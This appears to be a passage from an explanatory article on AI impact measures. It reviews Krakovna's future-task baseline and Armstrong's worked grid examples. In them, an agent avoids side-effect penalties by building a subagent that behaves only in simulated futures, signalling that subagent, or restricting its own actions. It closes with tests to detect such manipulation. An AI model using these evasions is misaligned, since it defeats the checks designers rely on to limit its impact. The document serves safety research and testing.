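| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
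| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The baseline works as intended in Sushi and has no drawbacks elsewhere. The neural network still fails to prevent about a third of the side effects in the largest grid.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* was published at NeurIPS, where reviewers noted that the grids were simple and that the future tasks only rewarded reaching a single state. One asked whether the agent would ever use its eggs for breakfast if it might need them for a cake. It would at the experiments' settings, because the researchers chose the largest weight on future tasks that still let the agent complete the current task (or, for the neural network, earn at least 90% of that task's reward). Another reviewer imagined a robot in a museum, which would need a future task for every statue it should avoid.

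The experiments provide no evidence either way about delayed effects, because nothing in these grids breaks later as a result of something the agent did earlier. The paper's door example is only a thought experiment. It would be easy to test in a small grid with a door, a vase that falls a few steps after the door opens, and one extra move to shut the door.

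## Checking whether the agent can manipulate the comparison

In the red light and open door examples, the agent does not manipulate the simulation. A more capable agent could arrange its surroundings so that the simulated futures match while the real future differs. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong described two ways to do this. The agent can build a second agent, called a subagent, to do the work, or it can restrict its own later choices. Armstrong worked out both by hand in small grids, so they show what a penalty would allow, but a real agent would still have to be capable enough to find them.

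### A subagent and an idle maker

In Armstrong's first worked example, *Appendix* (2020), a robot earns its task reward by pressing a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the way contain special squares. Once the robot reaches one, it can teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designer adds an auxiliary reward for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

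If the nearest special square is $k$ turns away, the robot can attain $\gamma^{k+1}$ of the auxiliary reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, moving from two turns away to one raises this from 0.73 to 0.81, and the robot is penalized for the change. So far the penalty works, since with a large enough auxiliary reward the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two turns from the nearest special square.

Now suppose there are parts for a second robot nearby. The first robot can assemble them without penalty, because it stays two turns from a special square and the fastest way to the red button is still to walk there and teleport. Once the subagent is running, its maker does nothing for ever. The subagent steps onto a special square and teleports to the blue button. (A commenter asked how the maker earns a reward for that. Armstrong replied that any robot on the button counts, or else the subagent can carry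 its maker there.)

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains why the single-step comparison can't stop an agent from avoiding the penalty by building a subagent. The baseline is the state that would have followed a no-op, and after building the subagent, the agent takes only no-ops. In a deterministic world, the actual state is therefore identical to the baseline, so every deviation measure gives 0 whatever the subagent does.

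That leaves the steps up to and including the subagent's activation. Armstrong's maker avoids a penalty in those steps by programming the subagent to stand still for two turns, then stay out of the way if its maker heads for the red button, and otherwise act freely. The attainable utility calculation assumes that the maker heads for the red button at once, so the subagent never interferes and the value doesn't change. Turner responded that the agent can make the formal measurement of its power differ from its actual power, and called this the main challenge still open in impact measurement.

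### What rollouts add

A rollout simulates what happens after the subagent is switched on. If the subagent then changes something that affects an auxiliary value, the futures with and without the subagent differ, and the maker incurs the penalty when it builds the subagent.

Armstrong answers that the rollout covers only futures in which the subagent's maker follows the default policy. As long as its maker follows that policy, the subagent can keep every auxiliary value where it would have been without a subagent. As soon as its maker does anything else, the subagent can act without this restriction. The penalty is then 0, and the subagent needs only some way to tell that it isn't in one of the simulated futures.

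The agent can easily manipulate the comparison if the designer uses one policy for the baseline step and another for the rollout. For example, the driver's baseline step may be a no-op while its rollouts follow the road. After building a subagent, the driver takes only no-ops. These match the baseline step, so both futures always start from the same state and the penalty is 0. The subagent can also see that nobody is following the road. Using separate policies helped with the spilled coffee, but here it leaves the subagent completely unconstrained by the penalty. Armstrong concluded that designers should use the same policy for both.

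If both are the no-op, an idle maker behaves exactly as it does in the rollout. Armstrong first suggested that the maker could send a signal, such as spinning on the spot. A commenter pointed out that the maker would be penalized for spinning. In the rollout after the spin, the simulated maker stands still and the subagent runs all over the grid, whereas in the baseline there is no spin and the subagent behaves itself. Armstrong then corrected the argument to say that, with a single no-op policy, the subagent has to behave as though it were under an initial inaction baseline that began when it was built.

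The agent might still avoid the penalty by repeating a signal to its subagent. Suppose the subagent moves only on turns when the agent spins, and freezes when the agent stands still. Each comparison then includes only one extra move by the subagent, rather than everything it will ever do. If that move doesn't change what the agent could attain, the penalty is 0 again.

### The stricter version

Under the rollout value, a subagent could offset an early gain in one auxiliary value with a later loss, as happened by accident with the worn-out pump. Armstrong's stricter version prevents this by penalising the difference at every simulated step.

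It may also force the subagent to prepare for more possibilities. The value at each simulated step assumes that the maker then switches from the default policy to pursuing one auxiliary function. A subagent that can read its maker's plans knows from the start which function that will be and can adjust that value alone, but one that can't read them has to stay ready to adjust all the values until its maker moves.

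But these requirements still apply only where the maker follows the default policy, except for the $k = 0$ term, which uses the state the maker has actually produced. This term is the same constraint as in the single-step comparison, and its weight in the stricter penalty is $1-\gamma$, or 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. When the subagent can tell the real future from the simulated ones, only this term constrains it, and the maker's no-ops reduce the term to 0 after the first step.

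### Krakovna's objections

In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna argued that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, so its failure with subagents is not a new problem. With rollouts, an agent can avoid the penalty for building a subagent only if the subagent never achieves an auxiliary reward. In the corridor example, the subagent goes only to the blue button. The designer could choose rewards that any subagent would trigger, such as a reward for being in any state other than the one before the subagent existed.

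Armstrong first objected that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he thought impossible. Krakovna answered that the program only has to recognise the starting state. She seems right, but such a reward can't distinguish creating a subagent from moving a chair, since both change the starting state.

This makes Armstrong's other reply more important. The designer will have set $\beta$ low enough for the agent to do something useful, so a penalty for building a subagent won't deter the maker if the safe ways of doing the task incur a larger one. The maker incurs its penalty once and then does nothing, and an intelligent subagent can control the auxiliary values much more finely than ordinary actions can.

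Krakovna agreed that the two penalties have to be compared, and added an example that supports his point. On the winding road, rollouts can penalise good driving at every bend, but a driver who builds a subagent to steer is penalised only once. She called this a general fault of inaction rollouts that needs fixing.

Krakovna also doubted that Armstrong's later version answered her objection, since the agent would still be penalized if a subagent it built achieved an auxiliary reward. Armstrong conceded that there are many constraints, especially with many auxiliary functions, but argued that if a human can satisfy them in a small grid, a highly intelligent agent could probably do so elsewhere. Nobody has proved this either way. Keeping thirty random values fixed while having a large effect on the world looks hard, but the subagent doesn't have to keep them exactly fixed.

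### When the baseline binds the subagent too

The initial inaction baseline doesn't depend on anything the maker has done, so it stays the same when the maker goes idle. How much it restricts the subagent depends on what the penalty measures. Armstrong and Levinstein measure coarse facts about the world, so a change counts whoever causes it, and the maker gains nothing by using a subagent. Attainable utility and relative reachability instead measure what one particular agent could do.

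The constraint still holds for losses of attainable utility. Suppose the maker is 15 turns from the red button and has to give its own legs to the subagent. The maker can then no longer reach the button, so its attainable utility falls from $\gamma^{15}$ to 0, a penalty of 0.86 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The maker can avoid this penalty only if the subagent obeys orders and could press the button for it.

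Gains work differently, as another of Armstrong's grids shows. The robot starts 8 turns from the red button and incurs a penalty for getting closer, so it takes a 28-turn detour to the blue button. If the robot builds a subagent, the subagent can walk straight past the red button and reach the blue one in 9 turns. The robot is still 8 turns from the red button and can't give the subagent orders, so the penalty stays at 0. This saves time if building the subagent takes fewer than 19 turns.

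The subagent is allowed to become able to press the red button, but not to press it. If the short corridor ran across the button, the maker could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, and its attainable utility would rise towards 1 as the subagent approached. The subagent would therefore have to go round.

Armstrong's results are:

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise, single-step comparison | Initial inaction baseline |
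|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | subagent escapes | subagent bound |
| Losses in what the agent could do | subagent escapes | subagent bound |
| Gains in what the agent could do | subagent escapes | subagent mostly escapes |

Relative reachability that counts only decreases is in the second row. Attainable utility that penalises all change is in the second and third rows, and Armstrong thinks this largely defeats its purpose, which was to stop an agent from gaining power.

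### An agent that pays to have fewer options

An agent can also manipulate the penalty without building anything. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong's July 2020 post, calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit its later choices. Others could exploit such an agent by making it give up reward in exchange for restrictions.

In the post's grid, a robot can move in four directions or do nothing. It earns $r$ the first time it stands on a blue button, and a single auxiliary function gives $p$ the first time it stands on a red one. If a move changes its distance from the red button from $n$ steps to $m$, the penalty is $p|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$.

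The robot starts 7 steps from the red button. It can walk straight to the blue button in 8 steps, passing 3 squares north of the red one. It can also take a 46-step detour that never comes closer than 7 steps to the red button but goes as far as 30 steps away. Its third option is to give up the ability to move south for more than 30 turns and then take the straight walk. While the robot can't move south, walking past the red button doesn't bring it any nearer to pressing that button, so it is penalized only for blocking its own movement.

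The table gives the total penalties for $p = 1$, without discounting over time. The last plan isn't in the post but follows from the same layout.

| Plan | Total penalty | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight walk | $2(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$ | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Detour | $2(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$ | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Block south for 31 turns, then walk straight | $\gamma^7 - \gamma^{34}$ | 0.45 | 0.22 |
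| Block south for 6 turns, then walk straight | $\gamma^4 - \gamma^9$ | 0.27 | 0.05 |

If the blue button is worth 2 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot ends up with 0.41 using the 31-turn block and 0.36 walking straight, so it would sacrifice up to 0.05 of reward for the block. The robot would not actually go south anyway, so the block removes only a choice that it would make in the hypothetical future used to calculate the penalty.

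Armstrong's post states that the long block has a smaller penalty than both other routes, but this is true only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.91. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, the straight walk has a smaller penalty than the long block. The conclusion still holds because a shorter block helps even then.

The post covers the stepwise inaction, inaction and initial state baselines. The numbers above are for the stepwise baseline. The other two compare the robot with one that stayed put, so the penalty at distance $n$ is $p|\gamma^7 - \gamma^n|$ on every step. The robot then gains from any restriction that loses it little reward and keeps the red button at least 7 turns away.

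In a footnote, the penalty for a rollout of length $l$ is multiplied by $\gamma^l$. Turner disagreed, because a rollout compares acting and then waiting with waiting throughout, and neither side is discounted again. The penalty still fails with this correction. If the comparison uses the last simulated step, the robot needs a block $l$ turns longer, but the totals are the same as before.

### Whether this counts as inconsistency

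One reply to Armstrong was that a penalty depending only on the current state and action is an ordinary reward function, and agents that maximise such functions are normally consistent over time. The disagreement is about whether the restriction is part of the state. Armstrong treats it as a change to the set of available actions, which is not recorded in the state but still affects the calculation of attainable utility. If the state does record that south is blocked, the agent is formally consistent.

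Armstrong accepted this in a follow-up. He concluded that the effect arises because attainable utility maximises over the agent's own actions, not because the baseline resets at every step. He added that the formal repair makes no practical difference. Instead of restricting its future actions, the robot now puts itself into a state where moving south does nothing.

A builder can partly close this gap by always computing auxiliary values with the full set of actions, so that merely promising not to go south has no effect. This doesn't help if the robot jams its own steering, because the jam is part of the environment.

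In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner claimed to prove that his penalty was dynamically consistent, meaning that an agent that scores a fixed plan now expects to give it the same score partway through. To achieve this, the agent carries past penalties forward. The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction and that the unit of impact stays constant, although the post's design recalculates that unit at every step.

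Turner's theorem and Armstrong's example are compatible. The robot can score "block south, then walk east" the same way from start to finish, as it can any other plan. The theorem doesn't address whether the robot should prefer a plan that includes the block.

### What a tester can look for

The tester can first check whether an action changes what happens if the agent then does nothing. From the state after each action, the tester can simulate several kinds of idleness, such as standing still, spinning on the spot and following the default policy. In most worlds these should lead to much the same future. If something elsewhere behaves very differently when the agent spins, it may be set up to respond to spinning as a signal. It is also suspicious if task reward keeps arriving during a long run of no-ops.

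Looking for new actors directly is harder. *Tackling the subagent problem* warns that any imperfect definition of a subagent gives the agent a reason to build something that falls just outside the definition. Armstrong gives the example of a boulder set rolling towards the blue button, which has no policy but achieves what a subagent would. Testing for effects is safer. The tester can remove the agent partway through an episode, let the world run on, and see whether the task still gets done. Auxiliary functions should also count the red button as pressed no matter who presses it. In testing, comparing against a world where the agent never acted will expose a subagent's effects, even if that baseline is unsuitable for training.

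To find restrictions that lower the penalty, the tester can take recorded routes, disable one action at a time for a few turns, and recompute the total penalty. In the grid above, disabling south for six turns lowers the penalty for the straight walk from 0.50 to 0.27 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Whenever the penalty falls, the agent would gain by giving up the disabled action, so the tester should check whether the agent can do that, including by damaging itself.

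*Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes a more general check, intent verification, which penalises any action that doesn't make the task reward more attainable than a no-op would. Turner designed it to catch known tricks, such as delaying impact until after the period that the penalty covers, or building a device that detects which reward the agent is pursuing and shows the agent whatever keeps the auxiliary values constant. Blocking south would fail the check, since the blue button is still eight steps away afterwards. So would a separate step that only programs a subagent to preserve the auxiliary values. But a coarse action such as "build a helper" could pass, because the helper does bring the reward closer. The check also penalises useful precautions, such as shutting the front door, which doesn't bring the shop any nearer. A failure is therefore a reason to examine the action, not proof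 of manipulation.
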